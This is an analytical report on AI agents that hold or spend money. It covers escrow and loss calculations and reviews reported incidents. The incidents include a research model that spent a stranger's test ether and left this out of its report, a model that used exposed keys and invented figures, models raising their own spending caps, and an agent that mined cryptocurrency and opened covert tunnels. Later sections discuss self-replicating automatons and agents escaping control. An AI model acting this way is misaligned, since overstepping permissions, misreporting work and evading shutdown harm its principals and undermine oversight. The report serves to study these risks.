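|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card, with most payments open to dispute | $1,500 | 0.8 | $0 | $300 |
| Card, with sellers who delivered what the agent ordered | $1,500 | 0 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Capped stablecoin wallet that the principal can empty | $1,500 | 0 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Bitcoin wallet whose only key the agent holds | $1,500 | 0 | $8,500 | $10,000 |

With the card, the other $8,500 never left the principal's account. A wallet with daily limits, such as Circle's, holds the full $10,000, but the user can stop the agent and move the remaining $8,500. If the issuer has frozen the wallet or the user has lost access to it, U becomes $8,500 and the loss is the same as with the bitcoin wallet.

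In the bitcoin wallet, the $500 cap is only an instruction. The table assumes that the agent follows it but does not return the balance. An agent that ignored the cap and spent everything in the first minute would make S equal to $10,000 and U equal to zero, and the loss would still be $10,000. In general, if the principal starts with P dollars and can withdraw nothing, U = P − S and the loss is

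L = (1 − r)·S + (P − S) = P − r·S.

If r is zero, the principal loses everything, however slowly the agent spends. The loss would fall to $1,500 only if the agent agreed to send back the $8,500, and the principal cannot force it to.

For the card and the capped wallet, how quickly the principal notices matters much more. Each extra day can add as much as $500 to S, and after 20 days the agent could have spent the full $10,000. If the cap resets at midnight, a 72-hour delay can allow four days' spending instead of three. For example, if the agent starts at 11 p.m. on Monday, S can reach $2,000 by 11 p.m. on Thursday.

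The formula leaves out the value of anything useful the agent bought, and the time and legal fees that recovery requires. It also measures only the principal's loss. If a seller shipped goods in good faith and a chargeback reverses the payment, r rises, but the seller loses the amount the principal recovers.

### Refundable payments on a blockchain

Nobody can reverse an ordinary blockchain payment. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026), which proposes a payment control system, therefore models a refund as a new payment linked to the old one, which stays on the record. Such a refund requires someone who has the money and is willing or obliged to send it.

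Escrow can ensure that the money is still there to recover, because a smart contract holds the buyer's payment until the seller delivers. Coinbase and Shopify built such a contract, the Commerce Payments Protocol, in 2025. It accounted for 0.5% of the Base payments that You and colleagues sampled. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, add rules for coordinating the contract with a seller's booking or order system. They work for XDC AI, which would operate the first deployment.

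Suppose the consultancy's agent books a flight for $512.40:

1. The airline holds a seat and reports when the hold will end. The agent receives a signed offer with the price and all the deadlines.
2. The agent signs an authorisation, and the contract takes $512.40 into escrow. The airline has not received anything yet.
3. The airline issues the ticket, and the operator sends the contract a signed receipt.
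4. The contract pays the airline, less a fee. This step is called capture.
5. If the airline cannot issue the ticket, the operator returns the money. If the operator does nothing, the agent can reclaim the money itself once the escrow expires.
6. If the consultancy cancels later, the airline's own fare rules determine the refund.

The timing has to prevent the airline from issuing a ticket just as the buyer takes the money back. Let tₑ be the time when the airline's hold ends, tₕ the time when the escrow expires and tᵢ the last moment for issuing the ticket. The protocol requires

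tᵢ + M < tₕ ≤ tₑ − δ,

where δ allows for clocks that disagree and M is the time needed to submit and finalise the capture. The suggested δ is 30 seconds, and M comes to less than five minutes. If the airline holds the seat until 6:00 p.m., the escrow must expire by 5:59:30. With M at a full five minutes, the airline has to issue the ticket before 5:54:30.

In the loss formula, r is 1 for money returned before capture. After capture, r depends on the seller's refund policy, so an agent that buys the wrong non-refundable ticket has still lost the money. The default refund window is 30 days or the seller's cancellation period, whichever is longer. After that, the contract rejects refunds, although the seller may still owe one under consumer law.

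The buyer also has to trust the operator. For shipped goods and travel, the proof of delivery is a receipt signed by the operator's own software. The receipt proves what the operator claimed and when, but not that an airline issued a ticket or a courier delivered a parcel. The buyer has a limited time, for example 24 hours, to challenge a false receipt, so an agent that nobody checks for three days could miss the deadline.

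Under the proposal, sellers don't get their money until they have delivered, and even then they may not be able to withdraw all of it. An ordinary x402 payment reaches them within seconds, and they never have to return it. In Mohammadkhani and colleagues' example, a 1.5% fee takes $7.69 of the $512.40 and leaves the seller $504.71. The operator can also hold back part of each sale as a reserve until the refund window closes. If the reserve were 10%, an assumed figure, another $51.24 would be unavailable for a month or more, leaving $453.47.

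The operator can also delay releasing that money and refuse new sales when a seller has too many refundable payments outstanding. These limits exist because the operator pays refunds from its own pool when a seller cannot. Without such refusals, a seller with a $100,000 limit and $90,000 outstanding could accept a hundred simultaneous $1,000 orders and end up with $190,000 outstanding. New sellers would probably face the tightest limits at the time they most need the cash.

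A trusted seller could get paid at authorisation instead, with refunds coming from its reserve. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the seller must then trust the operator to hold that reserve. They have not yet deployed or measured any of this. They plan to run thousands of trial bookings with deliberate faults, such as network outages and duplicate refund requests.

Whoever requests a payment can also choose not to use escrow, and a fraudster who persuades an agent to pay will ask for an ordinary transfer. The principal's wallet would therefore have to refuse any payment above a set limit unless it goes through escrow. The consultancy could reasonably set that limit at $20. Its look-ups cost a tenth of a cent each, so they would still go through, but a fraudster would have to keep each request to $20 or less and try to collect many of them before the agent reached its daily cap.

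## Losses and unauthorised spending by agents so far

Agents have already given money away by mistake, paid attackers and spent a stranger's tokens. Some of these cases are errors, where the agent gets a fact wrong, such as how many tokens it holds. Others are deceptions, where an outsider tricks the agent into paying. The rest are overreach, where the agent uses money or equipment without permission, usually to finish its task.

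A spending cap enforced outside the agent limits the damage from errors and deceptions. It helps much less against overreach, because an agent with no budget left may look for someone else's money. The loss formula in the previous section does not include that harm.

| Case | Kind | What the agent spent | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde, February 2026 | Error | Memecoins worth about $250,000 when sent and about $450,000 later | Good for the transfer and the sale, which are on a public ledger; only the operator's word for the cause |
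| AIXBT, 2025 | Deception or break-in | About $100,000 in ether | Good for the loss; accounts of the cause conflict |
| Grok and Bankrbot | Deception | About $150,000 | Weak, and the amount returned is unconfirmed |
| OpenAI research model, June 2026 | Overreach | Network fees in test tokens with no market value | Fairly good; OpenAI describes the model's reasoning but withholds the amount and the address |
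| Alibaba's ROME agent, in training | Overreach, though the link to its task is unclear | Computing time | The developers' own paper |

The table leaves out losses from faulty code written by models, which are programming errors, not payments by an agent. ITC.ua's *Криптовалютный ИИ-агент по ошибке подарил попрошайке $442 000 вместо $350* mentions an error in code from Claude Opus 4.6 that cost Moonwell, a blockchain lending service, almost $1.8 million, more than all the amounts in the table combined.

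### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift

Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, launched an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde on 20 February 2026. According to ForkLog, he gave the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, told it to turn the money into $1 million, and opened an X account for it. Strangers then created a memecoin called LOBSTAR and gave the agent about 5% of the supply, much as others had sent tokens to Truth Terminal.

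Two days later, an X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from "a lobster like you" and asked for 4 SOL to pay for treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of about 52 million LOBSTAR.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (pashpashpash) blames the agent's loss of memory. According to SolanaFloor's summary of his technical explanation, the name of one of the agent's tools exceeded a character limit, causing a crash that prevented the software from saving what it needed from the conversation. After Pash restarted it, the agent still had its long-term notes but had lost its record of its wallet balance and the donated tokens.

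The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR to give to the man. It then checked its balance, assumed the whole amount was what it had just bought, and sent it all. Checking the balance before the purchase as well would have exposed the mistake. If the tokens it sent were worth $250,000, or about half a cent each, $300 would have bought roughly 62,000 tokens. The agent sent more than 800 times that many.

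Pash's account is more likely than an X user's suggestion, reported by ITC.ua, that the software confused millions with thousands. That mistake would fit the amount well, because 52,000 tokens would have been worth about $250, not far from the value of the 4 SOL requested. But it would then be a coincidence that the inflated number matched everything the agent held. Pash's account explains both facts, though he is the only source for what happened inside the software.

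Sources also disagree about how much the agent meant to give. Marino and Juels say $100, while the agent posted that it had intended to send $4. Pash's figure of about $300 deserves the most weight, because he could see the purchase and the figure is close to his $320 valuation of the request. The agent may have written 4 SOL as $4 in its post.

Estimates of the loss differ mainly because the token's price changed. ITC.ua values the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $442,000 after news of the mistake raised the price. SolanaFloor later put them at almost $550,000. *AI取引ボットが約3800万円を誤送金、ミームコイン市場で波紋* (林田, Coinspeaker) reports that LOBSTAR's market capitalisation passed $11 million within a day, and 5% of $11 million is $550,000.

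The recipient sold the tokens in about 15 minutes for roughly $40,000, or 16% of their value at the time of the transfer. The sale briefly crashed the price because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. Pash would have faced the same shortage of buyers if he had tried to sell quickly that day, so his practical loss was probably closer to $40,000 than to $450,000. He had paid nothing for the tokens, which were donated.

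Marino and Juels write that the episode raised the price of SOL by 32%. This must be a mistake, because SOL is one of the largest cryptocurrencies and a gift of memecoins could hardly raise its price that much. 林田 and the news summary *AI bot’s tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile* both say that it was LOBSTAR that rose. The summary also mentions speculation on X that the episode was a publicity stunt.

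Pash may have had a financial reason to stage a mistake. ForkLog reports that LOBSTAR's creators had set the agent's wallet to receive the token's fees, and 林田 puts trading in the following 24 hours at more than $36 million. At an assumed rate of 0.5%, the wallet would have received more than $180,000, several times what the recipient of the tokens got for them. The mistake could therefore have been profitable, but this is not evidence that Pash planned it. He writes that he at first suspected an attack on the agent.

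A $500 limit per payment would have stopped the transfer if it had covered every token in the wallet. Circle's caps apply only to its two stablecoins, so they would not have blocked the LOBSTAR transfer. A cap that covers other tokens needs a reliable price for each one, which is difficult to get for a memecoin that is a few days old. Pash apparently wanted few restrictions in any case. ITC.ua quotes him advising other developers not to put guardrails on their agents.

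Nobody could reverse the blockchain payment, and Pash had no provider to claim against because he ran the agent himself. Customers who use a provider's agent may still depend on the provider's goodwill. Hua and colleagues give the example of a Replit coding agent that deleted a production database. Replit's chief executive voluntarily and publicly promised the affected user a refund.

### AIXBT, Grok and Bankrbot

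In 2025, AIXBT, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X, lost about $100,000 in ether. Marino and Juels call this a command injection attack, in which an outsider's text makes a program carry out an order that its owner never gave. According to other accounts, an intruder got into the control panel used to direct the agent.

If the attacker used the control panel, the model may have worked as intended. The case would then resemble the theft of an employee's password, and training the model to distrust strangers would not have prevented it. Better training might have helped if the attacker deceived the model directly. The same valid payment would appear on the ledger in both cases, so only the operators' internal logs could show where the order came from.

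A cap would have limited the loss under either explanation, but only if the intruder could not have changed it from the same control panel. The ether is not known to have been recovered, and it has no issuer that could have frozen it.

In the other case, an outsider obtained about $150,000 by getting Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce text that Bankrbot accepted as a genuine order. Bankrbot is a program that carries out cryptocurrency transactions in response to messages on social media.

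Each program can look safe when its developers test it alone. Grok answers strangers, and a foolish answer normally costs nobody money. But such an answer becomes dangerous if a payment program treats Grok's posts as instructions from a wallet's owner. The payment program should therefore check whether the owner has approved the transfer, not just which account posted the message.

It is unconfirmed how much of the $150,000 was returned. Any return would have depended mainly on the recipient. If the payment was in a token with few buyers, the dollar figure needs the same caution as the figure for Lobstar Wilde.

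### The OpenAI model that used a stranger's test tokens

On 26 June 2026, during internal training, a research model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family had to update a cryptocurrency trading prototype and put its smart contracts on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum. This requires a network fee in test ether, which has no market value and is usually free to developers from services called faucets. According to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company "supplied no funded wallet" and gave no permission to spend from an account the model found.

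The model tried the faucets without success. It then checked 362 addresses derived from publicly known recovery phrases, which are lists of words that wallet software uses to compute private keys. One address held enough test ether. The model signed the transaction with that account's key, and the fee came out of that account.

OpenAI's records show that the model questioned whether using funds from a crypto wallet was ethical. According to The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet*, the model decided that using them was acceptable because they were effectively abandoned and had no value. Its final report presented the work as complete without mentioning where the fee had come from.

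The model had custody of the account because it had the key, but it had neither spending authority nor ownership. The breach was arguably trivial, because test ether exists for trying things out and someone who keeps it behind a public recovery phrase can hardly expect others not to use it. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* also reports that the model moved no ether to another wallet and spent only the network fees.

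OpenAI is more concerned about how the model reached its decision. In a report quoted in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), it warns that a model may rely on "its own judgment about likely harm" and go ahead without the owner's consent. This concern applies even though the tokens had little value. The model could have stopped and asked for test ether, or at least disclosed afterwards that it had used someone else's.

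Engadget says the agent hid what it had done. The agent's summary clearly omitted the step, but intent to conceal is harder to establish because summaries of long tasks leave out many steps. Still, the model had deliberated about this step, so it is less likely to have left it out as unimportant.

The case is weak evidence that the model would steal real money. One of its two reasons for going ahead was that the test ether had no market value, which is not true of ordinary ether. The opportunity would also be rarer, because thieves quickly empty accounts on the main network if their recovery phrases become public. The incident is better evidence that denying an agent a budget may not stop it from spending. Giving the model a small amount of test ether would have removed its reason to look for someone else's.

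OpenAI discovered the incident 91 days later, on 25 September, while reviewing earlier model activity. In that time, a faulty agent with a $500 daily cap could spend $45,500 if its principal didn't notice and its account held enough money. OpenAI says it has since restricted internet access in similar situations and extended its monitoring to all model activity, with an alert to security staff if a model gets online without permission.

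Outsiders can check only part of the report OpenAI published in October. The company withheld the amount, the wallet address and the recovery phrase, and nobody has identified the owner. Without the address, outsiders can't find the payment on Sepolia's public ledger. However, OpenAI had little to gain by inventing an embarrassing failure of its own model.

Even an agent with no means of payment can cause a financial loss by using someone else's access keys. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that used exposed access keys without authorisation while looking for earnings figures. When it still could not get the figures, it made them up. If a service charges for each request, the owner of such a key may receive the bill.

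*I-HITL*, a controlled study by Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues at Cornell Tech and Yale (2026), found the same tendency. Nine of ten models raised their own spending cap at least once.

### The Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME is an experimental agent that researchers at Alibaba trained to carry out multi-step work, such as making travel plans. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME mined cryptocurrency with graphics processors meant for its own training. Miners' computers compete to add the next block to a blockchain, and the winner receives new coins. Marino and Juels add that the agent opened covert network tunnels, which carry hidden traffic to another machine.

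The developers wrote in their paper, quoted by Live Science, that the behaviour arose "without any explicit instruction" and outside the intended sandbox, the closed environment where they ran the agent. They concluded that current models remain "markedly underdeveloped in safety, security, and controllability", according to Tyson in Tom's Hardware.

The mining cost Alibaba money even if the agent transferred none out of the company's accounts, because Alibaba had to supply the processors and electricity. Mining also gets around a ban on transferring cloud credits, because an agent can use the credits to earn coins that it can send to anyone. Such a ban therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the programs the agent may run.

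The agent's reason for mining is less clear. Paying a fee on Sepolia helped the OpenAI model complete its assignment, but mining does not obviously help with planning a trip. Marino and Juels explain that an AI system might seek money whatever its final aim, because money helps with almost any goal. On this view, the mining could be an early sign of an agent collecting resources for later use.

A simpler possibility is that the model was imitating human criminals, who often install mining software on servers they have broken into. Descriptions of this are common online, and a model that tries many commands during training might reproduce the pattern without any plan for the coins. A human intruder on the training servers could also have left similar traces.

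The developers could test these explanations by matching the network traffic to the agent's recorded commands and checking which address was due to receive the coins. An address copied from a public script would suggest imitation, but if the agent had created and kept the key to a new address, that would be much stronger evidence that it was trying to acquire money.

### How often this happens, and whether agents have hidden aims

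These cases can't show how often agents lose or misspend money. Successful payments rarely make the news, and a company that loses $300 to a bad purchase has little reason to announce it. Crypto losses are probably over-represented because outsiders can see the transfers and because memecoin prices produce large headline figures. The table is therefore not good evidence that agents with wallets fail more often than agents with cards.

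*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader collection by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards, the reports a developer publishes about its models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference may reflect how much each company published more than how its models behave. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

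A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let N be the number of tasks that agents carry out, p the chance of unauthorised spending in each task, d the chance that someone detects it and s the chance that a detected case becomes public. The expected number of public cases is

N × p × d × s.

Suppose agents have carried out ten million tasks and ten cases are public. If every case becomes public, p is one in a million, but if only one case in a thousand does, p is one in a thousand. Nobody has good values for N, d or s, so the public record is compatible with both rates.

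The number of known cases can also rise because companies search harder. OpenAI found the test-token incident after expanding its monitoring. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company classed two other incidents as "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later. Global News reports in *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI warns that its individual reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

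There is even less evidence that the agents had hidden aims. Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away, which an agent that secretly wanted money would be unlikely to do. The deceptions served the aims of outsiders. OpenAI's model broke a rule, but it used the test ether for its assigned task and took no more than the fees. Mistakes and excessive zeal would be much less plausible explanations if an agent kept money after finishing its work, moved it to its own address and hid this across several tasks. Alibaba's case comes closest to this, but imitation could also explain the mining.

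The lack of a clear case is only weak reassurance. A misaligned agent might behave well while its limits are low and its principal is watching, and its payment record would look like a reliable agent's. Asking the agent about its aims would not settle the question either. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI saw an agent in training write a task summary that proposed inventing missing historical data and hiding this from the user. A principal who wants to know what an agent did with money therefore needs payment records and logs that the agent cannot alter.

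## When assets leave every principal's control

Pash could not get Lobstar Wilde's tokens back, but a court could order the man who received and sold them to repay. An asset can also end up under the control of software that nobody can direct.

An asset has escaped if an agent or another program can still spend it, but no principal can revoke that power, withdraw the balance or recover the payments, and no third party can do so in practice. If a fire destroys the only copy of a bitcoin key, the coins are lost but have not escaped, because no person or program can spend them.

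The words "in practice" exclude remedies that are possible but nobody would use. The people who run a blockchain's computers can agree to change its rules and undo a theft, as many of Ethereum's operators did in 2016 after an attacker drained an investment fund called The DAO. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their principals, points out that this required a contested change to the entire network. Nobody would organise such a change to recover a consultancy's $10,000.

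For an agent to keep using money after it escapes, four conditions have to hold:

1. No person holds the private key or can change the rules on its use.
2. The asset has no issuer that could freeze it. Bitcoin and ether meet this condition, but the main dollar stablecoins don't.
3. Enough sellers accept payment without checking the buyer's identity.
4. The agent's computing does not depend on an account or machine that the original principal controls.

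The third condition is becoming easier to meet. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models for cryptocurrency, and reports that some cloud providers are starting to accept it too.

Some computing networks could help with the fourth. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies interact, describes networks such as Akash and io.net, where many independent owners rent out processors. Akash claims average savings of 70–85% compared with Amazon's cloud service. Any owner can switch off their machine, but the agent can then try to rent another.

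### Four cases

| Case | What the principal can do | What others can do | Has the money escaped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has a capped card | Cancel the card and dispute payments | The bank can decline any payment | No |
| An agent alone holds the key to a stablecoin wallet | At most, switch the agent off | The issuer can freeze the tokens | No, but the agent could swap them for ether |
| An agent holds ether, and its key is in a secure enclave | At most, switch the machine off | The machine's owner can switch it off | Only if the agent can restart elsewhere with its key |
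| A smart contract holds ether and keeps paying after its agent stops | Nothing, if the contract has no owner and no off switch | Nothing, short of changing the network's rules | Yes, if the payees are also out of reach |

Before anyone gets the stablecoins frozen, the agent can swap them for an asset that no one can freeze, which puts the money beyond every principal's control. A principal who runs the agent can prevent this by switching it off first, unless it has already copied its key to another machine.

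Keeping an agent's keys inside a processor's secure enclave doesn't necessarily put its money beyond human control. Autonomys, a company that sells storage to AI developers, describes a "Funding Agent" whose keys are created inside an enclave and which no human ever sees. Even if that is true, whoever owns the processor can turn it off, and the program may let an owner take the money back.

A person can still control an agent whose rules are permanent. The developers of the agent in *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) irreversibly gave up the right to change its blockchain programs on 2 August 2026. The paper uses "unstoppable" in this limited sense, and acknowledges that an operator who holds the agent's key can still act as the agent.

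A smart contract is the clearest case of assets leaving every principal's control. Suppose an agent puts 2 ether into a contract that releases 0.1 ether a month to a fixed address. Someone has to send the contract a transaction to trigger each monthly payment, but the payee has a good reason to do so. If the principal deletes the agent the next day, the contract can still pay for 20 months. A court could order the payee to return the money, but only if someone can identify the payee.

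A contract that needs facts from the outside world is easier to stop. For example, a contract that pays only when ships are late needs an oracle, a service that reports such facts to the blockchain. Allen and colleagues suggest that oracles could refuse to serve contracts that look dangerous, though they warn that someone could set up a rogue oracle that never refuses.

Truth Terminal's tokens have not escaped, because people hold the keys.

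### Conway

In February 2026 Sigil Wen, a Canadian engineer, announced that he had built the first AI that earns its own existence, improves itself and replicates without a human. Banyan Hill's *The Internet Is Being Rebuilt for Machines* quotes his website's claim that the first one was already running and earning. He called this kind of agent an automaton and named the project Conway, after the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns.

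The project has two main parts. The automaton is an open-source program that anyone can download. Conway Cloud rents servers and language models to these programs for stablecoins, without requiring a human's account.

According to the documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton*, a person starts an automaton by running a program that creates an Ethereum wallet and uses it to register for Conway's services. The person then enters a name for the automaton, a first instruction and the creator's address. In each cycle of the program's loop, the model receives its credit balance and history, chooses a tool, and receives the result. As the balance falls, the program switches to a cheaper model and runs less often, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

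An automaton can also edit its own code and pay for a copy of itself, which gets a separate wallet. Every copy inherits three laws. The first forbids harm, including fraud and unauthorised access to other systems, even if the automaton must stop operating to comply. The second requires the automaton to earn its money by honest work.

An ordinary automaton fails at least two of the four conditions for escape, although the documentation says "No human operator required". It pays in stablecoins, which an issuer can often freeze. The person who installs it presumably controls the machine on which the program creates the key, and so could copy the key. If the automaton runs on Conway Cloud, it depends on Wen's computers, though perhaps not on its creator's. The creator also has the right to audit every change the automaton makes to itself.

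TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) summarises an interview in which Wen described heavy use in the first weeks. He said that thousands of automatons were checking for updates, that the agents used up server credits within minutes each time he loaded $1,000, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards.

These figures count against the claim that the agents paid for themselves, since Wen was paying. He was also vague about which agents made money. He said a profitable agent, like a human trader, would not advertise its strategy. That is reasonable for a strategy still in use, but he could publish an automaton's total income and costs after it had stopped, excluding any money from its creator.

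Little evidence shows what became of the project. Wen wrote in the documentation that he had bought more servers, but at the time of the interview he had announced no funding or company structure. *Surviving as an AI Agent*, an article published under the agent name Fortune Cat, reports a balance of about $7.61 after more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. Nobody has verified this account, and a positive balance could come from a creator adding money. There appear to be no independent accounts of an automaton covering its costs for several months.

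### Buterin's objections

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied to Wen on 19 February 2026. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* quotes him as opening with "Bro, this is wrong."

Buterin's main objection was to "lengthening the feedback distance" between humans and AIs. An agent that works unchecked for weeks gets fewer corrections. For now, he wrote, the result is "slop" that solves no useful problem. Once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, the same distance would increase the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humans. He thought people should now be choosing the direction of AI development instead of speeding it up further.

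He also objected to Wen's use of Ethereum, which he thinks is meant to free people. He did not want it to free something else to act independently while people's situation stayed the same or got worse.

The third objection, in Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402*, is that the agents are not sovereign at all, because their models run on the computers of highly centralised companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Conway's documentation lists Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The companies behind these models can refuse an automaton's requests however much ether it holds.

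The list also includes Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Anyone with enough processors can run it, so no single company can withdraw it from every automaton. Buterin's objection to central companies is therefore weaker for agents that use such models. But those agents would also be harder to stop, because they lack the safeguard of depending on a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. That makes his concern about irreversible outcomes more serious.

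Wen defended the project as safety work, arguing that it is better to build autonomous agents in the open, where others can see how they develop, than in secret. Publishing the code lets outsiders inspect the program, but it doesn't show them what thousands of running copies are doing. Anyone can also download the code and delete the three laws before starting it.

### Can an agent pay its own bills?

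Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue R over some period is at least its operating cost:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The costs are for model use, outside tools, hosting, payment fees, and work that fails and has to be repeated. They vary widely:

| Agent | Reported or estimated cost per day | Income needed in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| An agent on iLands, a site whose agents accept paid work | About $0.30 to $3 | $9 to $90 |
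| An agent using Claude Sonnet on Build or Die, a similar experiment | $11 | $330 |
| A cheap model running without a break, on a $5-a-month server | $24.17 | $725 |

The third row combines the $5 server in Conway's sales pitch with Qu and colleagues' report that the model MiniMax M2.5 can run for about $1 an hour. The other two costs come from claims by an iLands agent and by Build or Die's maker.

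An agent with the costs in the third row would have to earn $24.17 a day to break even. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or $28.57 a day. At those costs, it would make a profit of $4.40 a day, but it would lose 40 cents a day if failed attempts added 20% to the cost of the model. The posts earned only about 10 cents each, and that income would end if the publishing platform removed mass-produced text.

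Freelance work pays more but is harder to complete. The Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, found that leading agents completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent needs an average of 40 attempts for each success. If a successful project pays $200 and failures pay nothing, the agent breaks even only if each attempt costs $5 or less. Few clients would keep hiring a freelancer who failed that often. Models have improved since then, so the current success rate is probably higher.

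Most known attempts to keep an agent running on such earnings have failed. Build or Die gives each agent a virtual machine and a wallet, and the agent stops when its deposit runs out. By the time it launched on Product Hunt, a site for presenting new products, 13 of its first 23 agents had stopped. One had built 35 browser games to raise money. An agent that spent $11 a day lasted less than a week. Build or Die's *The Graveyard* later listed 66 stopped agents, including some that their users had shut down.

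At least one agent on iLands found a paying customer. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its 'Life'*, the podcaster Conor Bronsdon (2026) recounts emailing an agent named Pip after its request for paid work had attracted over a million views on X. Pip did not answer, but another agent, which used the name Sarah Kelly, offered him an article. He paid $5 for it and $3 for an extra section.

By that agent's figures, $8 would cover three days to four weeks of activity. The sale may be hard to repeat, because Bronsdon was partly paying for the novelty of an agent writing about its running costs. He suspects that messages from strangers had used up Pip's budget. A short reply costs about one cent, so answering a thousand emails from curious people would cost $10, more than the other agent earned from its article.

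Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested a more ordinary business. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, while people from the AI safety company Andon Labs restocked the shelves. The model sold metal cubes at a loss and gave out too many discounts, and the shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which newer models had better tools and rarely had a week with a loss. But that same month, journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded the agent running a vending machine in their office to give away its stock, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

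Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Stronger models have come out since. These profits show that a model can keep to a business plan over a long period, which earlier models often failed to do. But the customers are simulated too, and a model running a real shop also has to deal with people who try to persuade it to give away stock.

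A profitable agent would still depend on its host, as Qu and colleagues point out. If the provider shuts down the machine, the agent stops, however much money it has. To survive, the agent would have to start new copies faster than providers shut them down. If a copy costs $50 to set up, an agent that makes a profit of $4.40 a day can afford one about every 11 days. Providers that found and removed each copy after a week would therefore eventually eliminate them all.

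Developers also have a reason to keep control of the money. Qu and colleagues compare agent copies that each keep their own earnings with copies that share a wallet with the developer or pay the developer part of their surplus. The researchers expect shared wallets and surplus payments to appear first, because the developer profits from both. With a shared wallet, the developer can also leave the agents without money by withdrawing the funds.

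An agent's money can leave every principal's control even if the agent doesn't break even, though. A grant of $50,000, the amount Andreessen sent Truth Terminal's creator, would cover $24.17 a day for more than five and a half years. Running out of money may not be permanent either. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes an agent's bankruptcy as "reversible by anyone with spare change", since a stranger can send more to its address.

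### Autonomy, anonymity and automaticity

Marino and Juels argue that cryptocurrency creates new ways for AI agents to cause harm, ones that would not exist if the agents used ordinary money. They derive three of these from the properties of blockchains:

- Autonomy follows from the fact that no bank or government can ordinarily block a payment or delete a contract. It may be impossible to stop a harmful agent from using the blockchain or to reverse what it has done.
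- Anonymity follows from the use of addresses instead of names. Investigators may not be able to tell which agent caused a harm, or whether an agent caused it at all.
- Automaticity follows from contracts that pay as soon as their conditions are met. Strangers can work for an agent without having to trust it or even know that it is an AI.

In one example, an operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Nobody can remove the contract, so it can keep taking money from new victims even if the agent has stopped. It is also hard to trace to the agent, which may be setting up more. The agent then uses the proceeds to offer a bounty for a crime, through a second contract that can pay whoever commits it even after the agent has been shut down.

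Automaticity matters most of the three for the definition of escape. The blockchain's own computers run a contract, so it doesn't need the working model and host that an agent needs. It can therefore keep running after a principal discovers the scheme and switches off the agent.

Marino and Juels concede that reasonable people disagree with them on several points. Blockchains are easier to control than Marino and Juels assume. Exchanges can identify customers, issuers can freeze stablecoins, and a public ledger can expose the person behind an address. Some contracts include a way to stop them, and Ethereum has reversed transactions at least once. They also accept that fears about AI errors, misuse and misalignment may be exaggerated, and that developers may find ways to make agents safe.

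They also consider the objection that these are old blockchain crimes with a new culprit. They reply that agents differ from human criminals because they can operate in large numbers, make mistakes, and seek money as a step towards other goals. This is only partly convincing, because victims of the pyramid scheme lose the same amount whether a person or an agent wrote the contract. The stronger difference is that prison deters some human fraudsters and stops others, but there is nobody to arrest when an agent has no known operator.

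Several of the proposed remedies have to be in place before the money moves. They include testing agents for harmful behaviour before giving them cryptocurrency, requiring a person's signature on payments, and building kill switches into the contracts that agents create. A kill switch cannot be added after deployment if the contract is unalterable.

### Unstoppable autonomous agents

Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release such an agent deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its closed environment and copy itself elsewhere. Juels co-edited their survey, so its concern about such agents is not independent support for his paper with Marino.

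Losing control of an agent is a different problem from losing control of an asset. If nobody can stop an agent that holds USDC, the issuer can still freeze the USDC. Even if a principal switches an agent off within a minute, the agent may already have put ether into a contract that nobody can stop.

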